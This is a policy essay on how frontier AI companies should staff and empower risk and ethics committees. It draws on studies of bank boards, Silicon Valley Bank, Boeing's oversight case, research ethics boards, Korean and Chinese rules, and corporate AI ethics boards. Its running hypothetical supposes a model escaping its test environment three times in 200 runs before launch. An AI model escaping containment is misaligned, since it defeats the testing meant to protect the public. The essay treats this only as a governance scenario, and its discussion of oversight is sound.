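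German evidence is similar to the American study's. In *Impact of Supervisory Board Members' Professional Background on Banks' Risk-Taking*, Froneberg, Kiesel and Schiereck (2015) studied 200 regional cooperative banks from 2004 to 2009. Banks with more financial expertise on their boards tended to take more risk and performed no better. Pressure from stock market investors can't fully explain this pattern, because cooperative banks belong to their members. The researchers suspect overconfidence among the entrepreneurs on the boards.

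Share prices are also a poor measure of safety. Erkens, Hung and Matos (2012), in *Corporate Governance in the 2007-2008 Financial Crisis*, found that among 296 financial firms in 30 countries, those with more independent boards had worse share returns in the crisis. This is weak evidence that independent directors made firms less safe, because share returns measure only what happened to shareholders. A board that raised new capital during the crisis could have protected depositors and still lowered the share price.

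AI developers have no deposit insurance, but a company cannot lose more than it is worth, and any harm beyond that falls on other people. If a model helped someone release a pathogen, most of the victims would not be shareholders. In the imaginary launch, an expert who took the shareholders' side could explain, perhaps correctly, why three escapes in 200 runs were unlikely to cost the company much. Her colleagues would find her more persuasive than the chief executive, but her expertise would not make the public safer.

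It therefore matters whom the expert is supposed to serve. Kolter sits only on OpenAI's nonprofit board, so the share price should influence him less than it does Anthropic's directors, who are allowed to put the public first but are not accountable to the public.

But the bank result probably exaggerates the danger of appointing a safety specialist. Only 12% of the experts in the American study were commercial bankers, and many of the others were investors or finance executives, whose work is largely about earning a return on risk. Their closest equivalent at an AI company would be a technology investor or a former product executive. Kolter is known for getting models to fail, which involves a different way of thinking. The study therefore gives good reason to be wary of "AI industry experience" as a qualification, but much less reason to be wary of people who test models for a living.

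### Risk officers with rank and pay

Banks also differed in how much standing they gave to the people who managed risk from day to day. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied 72 listed American bank holding companies, which held 78% of the banking system's assets at the end of 2007. They scored each company every year on six points:

- whether it had a chief risk officer
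- whether that person was an executive officer
- whether he or she was among the five best-paid executives
- how his or her pay compared with the chief executive's
- whether at least one independent director on the board's risk committee had worked in banking or finance
- whether that committee met more often than the average one

Ellul and Yerramilli used a statistical procedure to set the weights. They measured the danger of large losses by each company's average share price fall on its worst 5% of trading days in the year, which came to 4.7% across the sample.

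Companies with stronger risk management before the crisis had fewer bad loans and better profits in 2007 and 2008. A risk management score one standard deviation higher was associated with losses about 11% smaller on the worst days. From 1995 to 2010, the reduction was between 5% and 13%, depending on the method. At the top of that range, an average loss of 4.7% on those days would shrink to about 4.1%. The effect is modest, but it held up in comparisons of each company with itself over time.

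Ellul and Yerramilli acknowledge that a cautious bank may take fewer risks and also pay its risk officer well, without the officer being the reason for the lower risk. Some of their evidence supports this reading. Banks that suffered most in the Russian financial crisis of 1998 did not strengthen their risk management more than other banks afterwards, and their scores remained lower. So a bad scare does not reliably lead a company to fix its oversight, which matters when an AI company promises to learn from an incident.

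The score includes a point for an expert on the risk committee, so the study cannot show that rank matters but expertise does not. Companies with more financial experience on the board as a whole tended to have weaker risk management below it, which suggests they may have treated the directors' knowledge as a substitute for a strong risk officer. An AI company could make the same mistake by appointing a famous researcher to its committee and then cutting the safety team or moving it down the hierarchy, even though a committee that meets a few times a year can't do that team's work.

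This result probably applies to AI better than the one about financial experts, because people in any industry who earn money from a risk have reasons to play it down, and someone needs the authority to contradict them. But rank and pay are only signs of authority. A head of safety with a large shareholding would score well on pay but also have a strong financial interest in launching the product. Banks have also had decades to learn how to measure their risks, whereas a well-paid head of safety at an AI company might still have no reliable way to measure the risks there.

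### Industry experience on audit committees

The best evidence in favour of expert members comes from outside banking. In *Industry Expertise of Independent Directors and Board Monitoring*, Wang, Xie and Zhu (2015) weigh two possible effects of appointing directors who have worked in the company's industry. These directors might spot things that outsiders miss, but they might also go easy on managers because they have faced the same problems and have friends in common.

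The sample was 445 large American companies from the S&P 500, excluding banks and utilities, between 2000 and 2007. Independent directors counted as industry experts if they had been directors or executives of another company in the same broad industry. The main outcome was the size of "abnormal accruals", accounting entries that a company's business does not explain. Managers can use them to make profits look better or smoother than they are.

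Wang and colleagues found that companies with more industry experts on their audit committees had smaller abnormal accruals, which are unexplained accounting entries. They compared a company at the lower quartile of the sample, with no such experts on its committee, to one at the upper quartile, where experts made up 40% of the committee's independent directors, or about two people. Abnormal accruals were lower at the second company by roughly a quarter of the average. Its chance of deliberate misreporting that later forced it to correct its accounts was also 1.6 percentage points lower, against an average of 8.4%, though the statistical support for this result is weaker.

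Several details bear on how to choose a committee:

- Industry experts on the full board made no significant difference to accruals. They had to be on the committee that did the checking.
- For accruals, experience from the past ten years helped and older experience did not. Experience as an executive helped, while experience only as an outside director had no significant effect.
- The share of members with general accounting or finance credentials had no significant effect in the main comparison, although earlier studies had found one.
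- The benefit was concentrated in companies that outsiders found hard to read and in those where the chief executive's pay gave more reason to manipulate profits.

All of this favours putting someone with recent, hands-on experience of frontier models on the risk committee itself. Both conditions in the last point also apply to frontier developers, which keep much of their evidence secret and whose leaders usually own a lot of stock. In AI, ten years is far too long a window for experience to count as "recent".

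Companies choose their directors, so honest companies may be more likely to appoint experienced ones. To account for this, Wang and colleagues used the number of nearby companies in related but not identical lines of business. That number affects how many experienced candidates live close by but should have little to do with a company's honesty. The result held, though companies that cluster together may still differ from others in other ways.

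The larger difficulty in applying the study to AI is that auditing has settled rules and outside directors have a personal reason to find problems, since they can lose other board seats when a company they oversee is caught misreporting. Bank directors who understood a profitable bet often had a reason to approve it. Expertise may make directors better at whatever they already have reason to do, which would explain why it went with more caution in one study and less in the other. A member of an AI committee who wrongly approves a model may suffer little, especially if the harm is slow to appear or hard to trace, while one who delays a safe model will face complaints within the week.

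The study is also little help with the recruitment problem. Large companies rarely invite executives from direct competitors onto their boards, so the experts in the sample mostly came from related businesses. For a frontier AI developer, nearly every business with comparable experience is a direct competitor.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Averages across hundreds of companies can't show what happens inside a boardroom. The Federal Reserve's April 2023 review of Silicon Valley Bank is more useful for that, because Fed staff had access to the bank's own papers and years of supervisors' letters.

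Silicon Valley Bank served technology companies and their investors. It tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 and put most of the new deposits into long-term securities, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. Deposit insurance covered only a small part of its deposits. On 9 March 2023 customers withdrew more than $40 billion. Managers expected them to withdraw over $100 billion more the next day, and regulators closed the bank.

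The bank lacked expertise at several levels. According to the Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*, a chapter of the review, supervisors told the incoming chair in 2022 that the board lacked experience of large banks. They and the bank also concluded that the chief risk officer lacked the experience for a bank of that size. The officer left in April 2022, and the search for a successor lasted until December. Meanwhile, a committee of senior risk officers, many of them new, ran risk management. Supervisors could have cited the vacancy as a breach of the federal rules on risk management, but chose not to because the bank was looking for a replacement. The bank had paid consultants to find and close the gaps in its controls, but their plan failed, and neither the directors nor the managers noticed until supervisors began to find problems.

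The directors were badly informed as well. The Federal Reserve found that managers' updates to the board did not properly highlight the bank's difficulty in finding cash until November 2022, four months before it failed. The bank had repeatedly failed its own test of whether it could survive a sudden loss of funding since July 2022, and managers had switched to less conservative assumptions, which hid part of the problem. In April 2022 they had also dealt with a breach of an interest rate limit by changing their assumptions about how long customers would keep their deposits.

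The directors were also to blame, not just their briefings. In November 2021, supervisors sent the bank six findings on its management of cash and funding. In May 2022 they sent three more, including one on the board's failure to oversee risk. The bank had also broken its long-term interest rate limits on and off since 2017. A director who had worked at a large bank might have asked why the assumptions kept changing when the limits began to constrain the bank. The bank's directors often treated supervisors' findings as paperwork and, in the Federal Reserve's judgement, put short-run profits ahead of managing risk. One of them told supervisors in 2022 that controls always lag growth. Managers' pay depended on earnings and share returns, with no measure of risk. Given the board's priorities, more expertise and better reports might have made little difference.

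Outside expertise did not guarantee a correct assessment either. In May 2021 supervisors still gave the bank their top rating for managing its cash and funding. One of their usual measures classed its deposits as stable. That measure suited ordinary regional banks, but this bank was unusual because much of the money was in large, uninsured accounts belonging to technology firms and investors who talked to each other.

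The Silicon Valley Bank case applies fairly well to AI companies, at least as a warning. Frontier developers also grow faster than their controls, and they set many of their own tests. A developer whose model failed a safety evaluation could switch to easier tasks or looser assumptions, and the new result would look like progress when presented to a committee. The committee needs to know when the test has changed, and it needs someone who can tell whether the change was reasonable. Government supervisors put Silicon Valley Bank's failings in writing more than nine months before it collapsed, but an AI company's committee may not receive a similar warning.

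### Boeing and the duty to have a reporting system

Boeing's main failure seems to have been that its directors had no regular channel for safety information. A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both crashes, flight control software that relied on a faulty sensor reading had repeatedly pushed the nose down. Boeing employed thousands of people who understood aircraft, so the company as a whole did not lack expertise.

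Shareholders sued Boeing's directors in Delaware, where the company is incorporated, for breaching their *Caremark* duty, named after a 1996 case. Directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system that brings the company's central risks to the board, and they must not knowingly ignore the warnings it produces. In 2019, Delaware's supreme court applied the duty to food safety at an ice cream maker after a deadly listeria outbreak. *Caremark* claims rarely succeed, and the judge in the Boeing case called them "possibly the most difficult theory in corporate law" to win on (Mondaq, 2021).

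In *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021), the Delaware Court of Chancery declined to dismiss most of the shareholders' case against the directors. The D&O Diary's *Del. Court Substantially Denies Boeing Duty of Oversight Claim Dismissal Motion* (2021) describes the two failures at issue: the board had no mechanisms for overseeing safety before the first crash, and it ignored red flags between the first crash and the second. The shareholders alleged that no board committee was directly responsible for aircraft safety and that managers were not required to report on it regularly. The court dismissed the claims against Boeing's officers, according to the law firm Potter Anderson's *In Re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*.

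The judge had to take these allegations largely as true at that stage, and the case never reached trial. In November 2021 the parties agreed to a settlement under which insurers would pay Boeing $237.5 million. Boeing also agreed to add a director with expertise in aviation, engineering or product safety, and to create an ombudsperson role to hear concerns from certain employees.

The new director and the ombudsperson address different faults. An expert on the old board would have known what to ask about the flight control software, but only if she had heard there was a problem. With a reporting system, the directors would have learned about the problem, though they might not have understood how serious it was. On the facts alleged, the lack of reporting was the more basic failure, because after the first crash even a layman could see that aircraft safety needed the board's attention. Boeing's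 troubles continued after it added expertise to the board. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737 MAX 9 in flight because workers had not refitted the bolts that held it. One accident can't show that the new arrangements were useless, but a director with an engineering degree is far removed from the work that caused it.

Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial arm are also Delaware corporations, so the *Caremark* duty covers their directors. A court would very probably treat dangerous behaviour by a frontier model as a central risk for a company that sells little besides such models. This gives directors a legal reason to insist on regular safety reports and to record how they respond to warnings. But the duty does not require them to understand the reports. In the imaginary launch, directors would probably satisfy it by sitting through a half-hour briefing on the three escapes and asking a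 few polite questions.

It also does little for outsiders. Shareholders bring these cases on the company's behalf, which is why the settlement money went to Boeing. The families of the people who died had to sue separately.

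## Who sits on ethics committees and what they are shown

The families of people killed in the Boeing crashes had no say in the company's decisions beforehand. An ethics committee is one of the few bodies in a company where someone might speak for people in their position, because it has to ask whether a product is acceptable to those it affects. Members who can answer that question often lack the expertise to find flaws in a safety evaluation.

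### What an ethics committee judges

Suppose the engineers have fixed the fault in the imaginary launch, and the risk committee has agreed to release the model. A city government now wants to use it to search 10,000 welfare claims for fraud. Of these, 200 are fraudulent. The model flags 160 of the fraudulent claims, along with 490 (5%) of the 9,800 honest ones. The city plans to stop payments to all 650 claimants, about three-quarters of whom have done nothing wrong, until an investigator has looked at each case.

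The model is working as the company and the city expect, and nobody is misusing it. A risk committee concerned with severe dangers would probably spend little time on the case. An ethics committee has to decide whether it is acceptable to stop 490 honest people's money to catch 160 cheats, and on what conditions.

Moral reasoning helps members separate points that a sales presentation tends to combine. The city saves money, but much of the harm falls on honest claimants, who have not agreed to it. A philosopher might ask whether the plan would be acceptable if most of the errors fell on one ethnic group, or if the city compensated people whose payments were wrongly stopped. Other members could supply facts that would mostly be missing from the model's test results. A lawyer would know whether the city may stop a payment before a hearing. Someone who has run a welfare office would know how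 long investigations take, which could decide the matter, because a two-day delay is a nuisance but after ten weeks many of the 490 will have missed their rent. A former claimant might point out that the warning letters go to addresses people have left.

The work of risk and ethics committees overlaps. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, April 2023) lists "What level of risk is acceptable?" and "How fair is fair enough?" among the hard questions in assessing AI risks. A risk committee answers the first question whenever it approves a launch, and that answer is partly a moral one.

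### Arguments for and against lay members

A lay member has no professional training in the technology under review and is not necessarily affected by it. In the welfare case, a retired judge would be a lay member but may never have claimed a benefit, while a claimant could be a programmer and so not a lay member.

One reason to include lay members is that experts in a field share its habits. An engineer who has spent a year reducing an error rate from 9% to 5% may see the 5% as a success, while a lay member sees the 490 households those errors affect. The lay member also has no career in the field to protect, so she risks less by asking awkward questions. Managers have to explain their decisions to her in plain language, and if they cannot tell an intelligent outsider why the city must stop payments before the investigation, there may be no good reason. Schuett and colleagues add that a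 diverse group is more likely to identify unprecedented risks, and that many AI companies are remote from the people their systems affect most.

The main argument against lay members is that they cannot check the facts the moral question depends on. If the company tested the model on claims from a different city, the true error rate might be 10%, and the committee would be debating the wrong case. A lay member may also defer to the specialists, as other directors may defer to a single AI expert. If she does not, they can outvote her, and the company can still advertise that it consulted the public. One claimant also cannot speak for all claimants. After a few years of briefings, a lay member may well think much like the staff.

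Most of these objections apply to a committee with one lay member and nobody to check the figures. Having two or three lay members and a technical member would answer them fairly well, particularly if an outside group, such as a claimants' association, nominated some of the lay members. Seats for affected groups make most sense when the committee is reviewing a particular use, because it is then clear who is affected. The general release of a frontier model affects nearly everyone, so it is much harder to say who should represent them.

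### American research ethics boards

The United States has required lay members on medical research review committees for decades. These committees, called institutional review boards (IRBs), must approve most research on human subjects before it starts. The Code of Federal Regulations' *IRB membership* (2020) requires each board to have at least five members with varying backgrounds. At least one must be mainly concerned with science, at least one must be mainly concerned with a nonscientific field, and at least one must have no other tie to the institution. The Food and Drug Administration's parallel rule for the trials it regulates also sets a minimum of five members, according to the current eCFR, the online edition of the code.

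Guidance from HHS, the US health department, classifies members as scientific or nonscientific by whether their training, background and occupation would incline them to see research as an insider does. Isidor (2003), in *IRB members should be knowledgeable, diverse*, notes that the regulations themselves define neither term. Isidor, who ran a commercial review board, adds that a board regularly reviewing biomedical research should have a physician at every meeting.

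The minimum is weaker than it looks, because one person can fill both the nonscientific and the unaffiliated seat. A lawful board could consist of four of a hospital's own scientists and one outsider, who could be outvoted four to one. The outsider would still have some influence, because the full board cannot approve a study at a meeting unless a nonscientific member is present. The board can also reject a study, and the institution's managers cannot then approve it. Few ethics boards at AI companies have had similar power.

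An AI company could copy these seats and voting rules, but its committee would need a wider scope of review. The federal rules mainly cover government-supported research and trials of regulated products, so a company that trains a model with its own money is largely outside them. Under those rules, an IRB also should not count the long-range effects of applying the knowledge, such as effects on public policy, among the risks of a study. If the welfare project began as a research pilot, an IRB would protect the claimants in the pilot but would have to disregard the claimants in cities that later bought the system. Protecting those later claimants is the main reason for an AI company to have an ethics committee.

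### South Korea's voluntary committees

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, provides for company ethics committees, according to CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025). The Ministry of Science and ICT (2026) lists Article 28, in the version amended that same week, as covering "private-sector self-regulatory AI ethics committees". AI businesses, schools and research institutions may set up these committees to help them comply with the government's ethics principles, according to IAPP's *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI*. The article appears to let the organisation choose most of the members, but to call for at least one outsider and one person able to judge social and ethical questions.

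A company can avoid even these conditions by having no committee. Chambers' *Corporate Governance 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, confirms that Korean law does not generally require one. The principles a committee would apply are also loose. The government announced them in August 2026 under seven headings, including fairness and inclusiveness, accountability, and transparency. The Korea Times' *Korea's AI ethics principles lack binding force, specificity* (2026) reports criticism that they are neither binding nor specific. In the welfare case, a Korean committee could cite "fairness and inclusiveness" against the 490 wrongful stops or "accountability" in favour of catching the 160 cheats, and the headings would not help it choose.

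### China's compulsory committees

China requires much more. Its general rules on science ethics, the *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2023, as translated in AGORA), oblige organisations to set up an ethics committee if they work in fields such as AI and their research touches on ethically sensitive areas. The rules took effect on 1 December 2023, according to *企业或需自设伦理委员会*, a note from the law firm Han Kun by 顾, 尤 and colleagues (2023).

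A committee must have at least seven members, serving renewable terms of up to five years. They must include specialists in the relevant science, people with backgrounds in fields such as ethics and law, both men and women, and members from other organisations. At least five must attend a full review meeting, with the different categories represented, and a decision needs the support of two-thirds of those present. At a meeting of five, two members can block an approval. This gives a minority more power than it has on an American review board, which can approve by simple majority.

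A newer set of rules applies these requirements to AI. Ten government departments adopted the rules on 20 March 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *Measures for AI Science and Technology Ethics Review and Services (Trial)*) and announced them on 3 April (Xinhua, *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance*, 2026). Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* includes an unofficial translation. The committee must now include experts in AI technology, its applications, ethics and law. The 2023 rules still govern anything the new ones don't cover, including the minimum of seven members and the two-thirds vote. A company whose own committee cannot carry out the review must send its application to an outside review centre.

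The AI rules also specify what the committee sees. The head of a project must submit:

- the algorithms and the principles behind them
- the sources of the data and how the team obtained it
- the methods of testing and evaluation
- the intended uses and users
- an assessment of the ethical risks, with plans for monitoring, prevention and emergencies

With these papers, a committee could ask good questions about the welfare project. But the person who wants approval writes the papers, and the list does not include raw test results or access to the model. The committee would know how the team measured the 5% error rate but could not repeat the measurement.

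The committee normally has 30 days to approve the project, require changes or refuse. It can later suspend or stop work it has approved. Two members can handle a low-risk case, but if they disagree or either has doubts, the case goes through the full procedure. This rule stops a chair from settling a disputed case by handing it to a small group, and any company could sensibly adopt it.

Three kinds of project need a second review by government-appointed experts: systems with a strong effect on people's behaviour, emotions or health; systems able to sway public opinion or mobilise people; and highly autonomous decision-making systems used where safety or health is at risk. Members of the company's committee cannot take part in this review. Projects can skip it if another approval process, such as the one for generative AI services, already covers ethics.

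These rules deal with committees' power better than the Korean ones, but they do little for the people a system affects. The review criteria cover discrimination and "algorithmic exploitation", and Geopolitechs connects the wider policy to ride-hailing and food-delivery platforms, but the rules don't require a driver or courier on the committee. The government's aims also go beyond protecting the public. Under an earlier draft, committees were to confirm that a technology would neither endanger lives nor undermine the "Communist Party-led social order", according to CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*. A committee with that task is unlikely to object when the risk comes from the state's own use of AI. There is little evidence yet of how the AI rules work in practice. The government began a regional pilot programme only in May 2026, according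 to Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026).

### A design study from 2023

Schuett and colleagues offer the fullest early list of options for companies that the law leaves free to design their own ethics boards. They examine boards that might advise directors, review model releases or interpret a company's principles. They doubt that one design suits every company.

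They expect most boards to need technical, ethical and legal expertise, as well as people from different regions and from historically marginalised communities. Senior members find it easier to get information and influence decisions, which matters most if the board can only advise. Famous members add prestige that the company can use in its publicity. Most of the boards they looked at had between 10 and 20 members. A smaller board reaches agreement more easily, but one member's conflict of interest has a greater effect.

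They think a special formation committee should often choose the first members, because a bad start can destroy a board. The board should preferably choose later members itself, since otherwise the company can gradually change the board's direction. Removing a member should require a special majority and a serious reason, such as breaking the code of conduct. Members should never be removed because the company disliked a decision.

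Schuett and colleagues prefer that a company fund its board indirectly, such as through a trust funded several years ahead, so that managers cannot threaten to cut the budget after an unwelcome ruling. They also advise a board to combine several sources of information, because managers may withhold facts or hide them in long documents. Internal boards have an advantage in getting information. Microsoft's AETHER committee, which had about 20 members and advised the company's leaders on AI, regularly brought engineers into its working groups. But senior managers can disband an internal board when they like, and its members risk their careers by opposing a launch. An external board is safer from both pressures and can make its decisions binding by contract, though it will probably receive less information, and receive it later.

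The study relies on examples and has no data on whether boards with these features made better decisions. It also predates most of the committees that frontier developers now have. Its advice on appointments and funding still fits well with what happened to four boards.

### What happened to four boards

Google announced its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council in March 2019, with eight members and plans for four meetings a year. Employees petitioned against the inclusion of Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her views on transgender rights and immigration. The inclusion of the head of a drone company was also controversial. Alessandro Acquisti, a privacy researcher, announced his resignation on Twitter, and Google closed the council about a week after announcing it. The council had enough expertise to be useful, with a leading philosopher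 of information among its members, but the dispute over appointments ended it before it held a meeting. Google had chosen every member itself, without a process that its staff or the public had reason to trust, and the council had no independent standing to help it survive the dispute.

DeepMind Health, a unit of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, built software for British hospitals. In 2016 it invited nine people, including the editor of a medical journal and a former member of parliament, to examine its work. These Independent Reviewers, as they were called, were unpaid, could question staff and commission outside checks, and published a report each year. In their second report, in June 2018, they pressed the company to explain its business model and its links with Alphabet. Five months later, Google announced that it would absorb the unit's main team, and the panel ended. Its expertise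 and access seem to have been good by the standards of such boards, and its members were willing to criticise the company in public. But it lacked power, including any right to continue when the company reorganised.

Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, had an AI ethics board with 11 members. Schuett and colleagues report that members received $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each meeting they attended. The board had two official meetings a year, so a member who attended both would earn $15,000, which is probably too little for anyone to depend on. The Policing Project, a separate organisation, supplied staff and drafted reports. In 2019 Axon followed the board's advice not to put facial recognition on its body cameras.

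Three years later, a majority of the board advised against even a small police trial of drones armed with Tasers. Within weeks, after a school shooting in Texas, Axon announced plans to develop such drones for schools, without consulting the board first. Nine of the 11 members resigned, and Axon paused the project. The members understood the technology and were independent enough to resign, so the board failed because it lacked power. Their resignations may have worked where their advice had not, but members can resign only once. Axon's next ethics council gives feedback on a limited number of products.

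Meta's Oversight Board has lasted much longer. It reviews decisions about what people may post on Facebook and Instagram, and its rulings on individual posts bind the company. Meta funds a trust for several years at a time, and the trust pays for the board. Schuett and colleagues put the budget at $20 million a year, more than 100 times what Axon's 11 members could have earned in fees. At the time of their study, the board had 22 members, who worked part-time for reported six-figure pay. Members serve three-year terms, which the board can renew twice.

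*What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (Yoshino and Lemos, 2026), written by two members of Meta's Oversight Board, reports more than 200 decisions and more than 300 recommendations. By the board's own count, Meta has adopted about 75% of the recommendations in whole or in part. That is a good record for an outside body, but the count treats a small change to a help page the same as a new policy, and "in part" does not specify how much of a recommendation Meta adopted.

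Meta's Oversight Board has struggled with limited access to information and limited power. In October 2021 it complained publicly that the company had not been fully forthcoming about "cross-check", a system that gave prominent users' posts extra review. Its decisions are binding only on individual posts. When Meta ended its American fact-checking programme and loosened its rules on hateful speech in January 2025, the board could only criticise the company afterwards for announcing the changes hastily.

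| | Google's council | DeepMind Health's reviewers | Axon's board | Meta's Oversight Board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 8 | 9 at the start | 11 | 22 in 2023 |
| Pay | Unclear | None | Up to about $15,000 a year | Six figures, reportedly |
| Access to company information | Never met | Staff and outside checks | Two official meetings a year, with contact in between | Material on each case, with some gaps |
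| Publication | Planned a summary report | Annual reports | Two annual reports | Decisions and recommendations |
| Fate | Closed within about a week | Ended after Google's 2018 reorganisation | Nine members resigned in 2022 | Still working in July 2026 |
| What failed | Independent appointment | Power | Power | Access and power, in part |

None of the four failed because its members lacked expertise. With so few cases this could be chance, and boards with ignorant members may attract less attention. But it suggests that filling an ethics board with distinguished people solves only the easier part of the problem. The right to publish was not enough either, since DeepMind Health's reviewers and Axon's board both had it. The one surviving board has money that managers cannot easily withdraw, and makes some decisions that managers must obey.

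### The case for binding decisions at AI companies

Yoshino and Lemos argue that frontier AI companies should set up independent bodies with most of the Oversight Board's features. Each body would make specific decisions about whether the company is living up to its stated values and publish its reasons. The company would have to obey some of the body's rulings and respond publicly to the rest. The body would have irrevocable funding and choose its own members from around the world. Members would serve fixed, staggered terms, and nobody could remove them without cause.

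They also want the body to apply standards that the company cannot change for its own convenience. The Oversight Board uses international human rights law. An AI company might instead commit in advance to a charter, or to a document like Anthropic's published constitution for Claude. In the welfare case, members could then ask whether stopping payments before a hearing violates a right the company has promised to uphold. This would give them a firmer basis than the Korean principles do.

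Yoshino and Lemos think Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is innovative but falls short of these standards. They object to its secrecy, to trustees' one-year terms and to the shareholders' power to override it. The short terms may matter less than Yoshino and Lemos suggest, because the trustees elect their own successors, so a trustee's place depends mainly on her colleagues. Their complaint about secrecy is stronger, because outsiders can read and assess the Oversight Board's reasons but have no comparable record of the trust's decisions.

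Both writers sit on the body they recommend as a model, which they admit is far from perfect. They also concede that AI raises different technical questions from content moderation, but insist that the problem of restraining powerful companies is the same.

The technical difference may matter more than they acknowledge. Someone deciding whether a post should stay up can read it, though they may need help with its language and context, while deciding whether a model is safe to release requires interpreting test results that may mislead even specialists. A globally representative body of lawyers, journalists and former politicians would be well placed to judge the welfare case, but not the three escapes from the test environment.

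The other objection is speed. The Oversight Board has made about 200 decisions since its first rulings in January 2021, or about three a month, and it mostly chooses which disputes to hear. According to Schuett and colleagues, the board's rules called for eight weeks' notice for in-person meetings and normally two days' notice for remote ones. The launch in the imaginary case is two weeks away. A mistake about a post is also easier to correct than a mistake about a model whose weights anyone can download.

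Neither objection rules out a binding body. The Chinese rules give committees 72 hours for emergency reviews, though a deadline does not ensure a careful review. Both the Chinese and American rules let a board call in outside specialists who advise but do not vote.

Giving the body questions that do not have to wait for a launch would probably work better. It could decide in March that the company will not supply models to agencies that stop people's benefits before a human has checked the case. If the city asked for its fraud detector in September, managers would already have a binding answer, and the body would have had months to hear from claimants, welfare offices and engineers. The risk committee would still decide whether the model is safe to release, with members who can read the test results and meet at short notice.

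## What makes a member independent

A member is independent if she has no job, financial interest or other tie that could bias her judgement of the company. Companies mostly judge this with tests that stock exchanges wrote for directors in general, which cover only some of these ties. The exchanges mainly wanted to protect shareholders from managers. An AI risk committee also has to protect people outside the company, whose interests can conflict with those of both managers and shareholders. A director can therefore pass every test and still have a strong incentive to let a risky launch go ahead.

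### What the stock exchanges test

The New York Stock Exchange's listing rules require most companies to have a majority of independent directors. The board must decide that each of these directors has "no material relationship" with the company. Some facts disqualify a person whatever the board thinks, such as having worked at the company within the past three years. Nasdaq, where Anthropic and Alphabet list their shares, has similar rules but different limits on business dealings.

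Audit committee members, who oversee the accounts, face a stricter test under SEC Rule 10A-3 (eCFR, *Listing standards relating to audit committees*). They cannot take any fee, however small, from the company for consulting, advice or similar work, and they cannot be in a position to control it. The rule covers only current ties. According to FindLaw's *SEC Adopts Final Rules Requiring Listing Standards for Audit Committee Independence*, the SEC expected the exchanges to address past ties, and it did not restrict most other commercial relationships.

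| Tie | NYSE | Nasdaq | SEC Rule 10A-3 (audit committees only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job at the company | Disqualifies for three years afterwards | Disqualifies for three years afterwards | Disqualifies only while it lasts |
| Pay from the company, apart from board fees | Over $120,000 in any 12 months of the past three years | Same limit | Any current fee |
| Company's dealings with the member's own firm | Over $1 million or 2% of the firm's revenue, whichever is greater, if she works there now | Over $200,000 or 5% of the recipient's revenue, whichever is greater, if she is a partner, executive or controlling shareholder | Current fees for legal, accounting, consulting or financial services, if she is a partner or executive |
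| Shares in the company | No limit | No limit | No difficulty up to 10% of the voting shares, if she is not an executive |

Percentage limits allow very large payments at very large companies. Suppose Novartis, whose chief executive Vas Narasimhan sits on Anthropic's safety and risk committee, became a major customer for Claude. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* puts Anthropic's sales in the first half of 2026 at $16 billion, and 5% of that is $800 million. Novartis could pay Anthropic that much in a year and Narasimhan would still pass Nasdaq's numerical test, though the board would have to consider whether the relationship affected his judgement.

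The lack of any limit on shares matters more for a safety committee than for an audit committee. The NYSE explains that its concern is independence from management, so it does not treat even a large shareholding as a bar in itself. This is sensible for accounts, because false accounts hurt shareholders and a director with $4 million in shares has a good reason to look for them. But if delaying a model would cut the share price by 5%, the same director would lose $200,000 by voting for the delay, while most of the people she might protect own no shares. Board fees do not count towards the pay limits either, and companies often pay directors in shares to align them with shareholders, as Anthropic noted when it announced its trust.

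None of these rules deals specifically with safety committees. The ban on taking any fee applies to the directors who check Anthropic's accounts, but not to the two who oversee its safety. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee belongs to a nonprofit with no listed shares, so the exchange rules do not apply to it.

### The controlled-company exemption

Some listed companies are also exempt from some of the rules. On the NYSE, a company is "controlled" if an individual, a group or another company has more than half the votes in electing directors. A controlled company does not need a majority of independent directors, or independent committees to nominate directors and set executives' pay. The usual justification is that a majority owner can restrain managers without help from the exchange. Nasdaq has a similar exemption, which Anthropic uses.

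The justification is an odd fit for Anthropic because the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which controls most board seats, has no money at stake and exists partly to restrain the company's commercial side. In effect, the Trust's control allows Anthropic to drop another safeguard. At NYSE-listed companies, the nominating committee also oversees the evaluation of the board and management. If Anthropic's committee does the same, Daniela Amodei, who is the company's president and sits on the committee, will help assess her own team, her brother the chief executive, and the directors meant to question them both.

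The practical damage is probably limited for now, because the trust can elect most of the directors whatever the committee recommends. It would be greater if the trustees passively accepted the committee's candidates. Anthropic must still have an independent audit committee, though newly listed companies get up to a year to complete theirs.

### Ties that the tests miss

The outside member in the imaginary launch could pass all of these tests and still find it hard to say "not yet". Suppose she is a professor of computer science who left the company's staff four years ago and kept shares worth $2 million. The company gives her university $5 million a year for research. Much of that money pays her doctoral students, and the company hires several of them when they graduate. The head of safety, who will present the test results, is an old friend. When her term ends, she wants to start a firm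 that tests models, and this company would be an obvious first customer.

Her old job falls outside the three-year window, and the exchanges set no limit on her shares. The NYSE does not count gifts to tax-exempt organisations as payments. The company would have to disclose a gift this large only if she were an executive officer of the university and the money exceeded 2% of its revenue, and professors are rarely executive officers. If the company bought research from the university instead, the limit would be $40 million a year at a university with $2 billion in revenue. The numerical tests do not cover her friendship or her plans for a firm. The board could still decide that one of these ties is material. But its members include people she is supposed to question, and they may have invited her because they already liked her.

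For a professor on the committee whose research the company funds, the grant is probably the tie she would feel most. If the company cut it after an unwelcome vote, her own salary would be safe, but she would have to tell her students that their funding had gone. Nobody at the company would need to threaten her, because knowing when the grant came up for renewal would be enough to put pressure on her.

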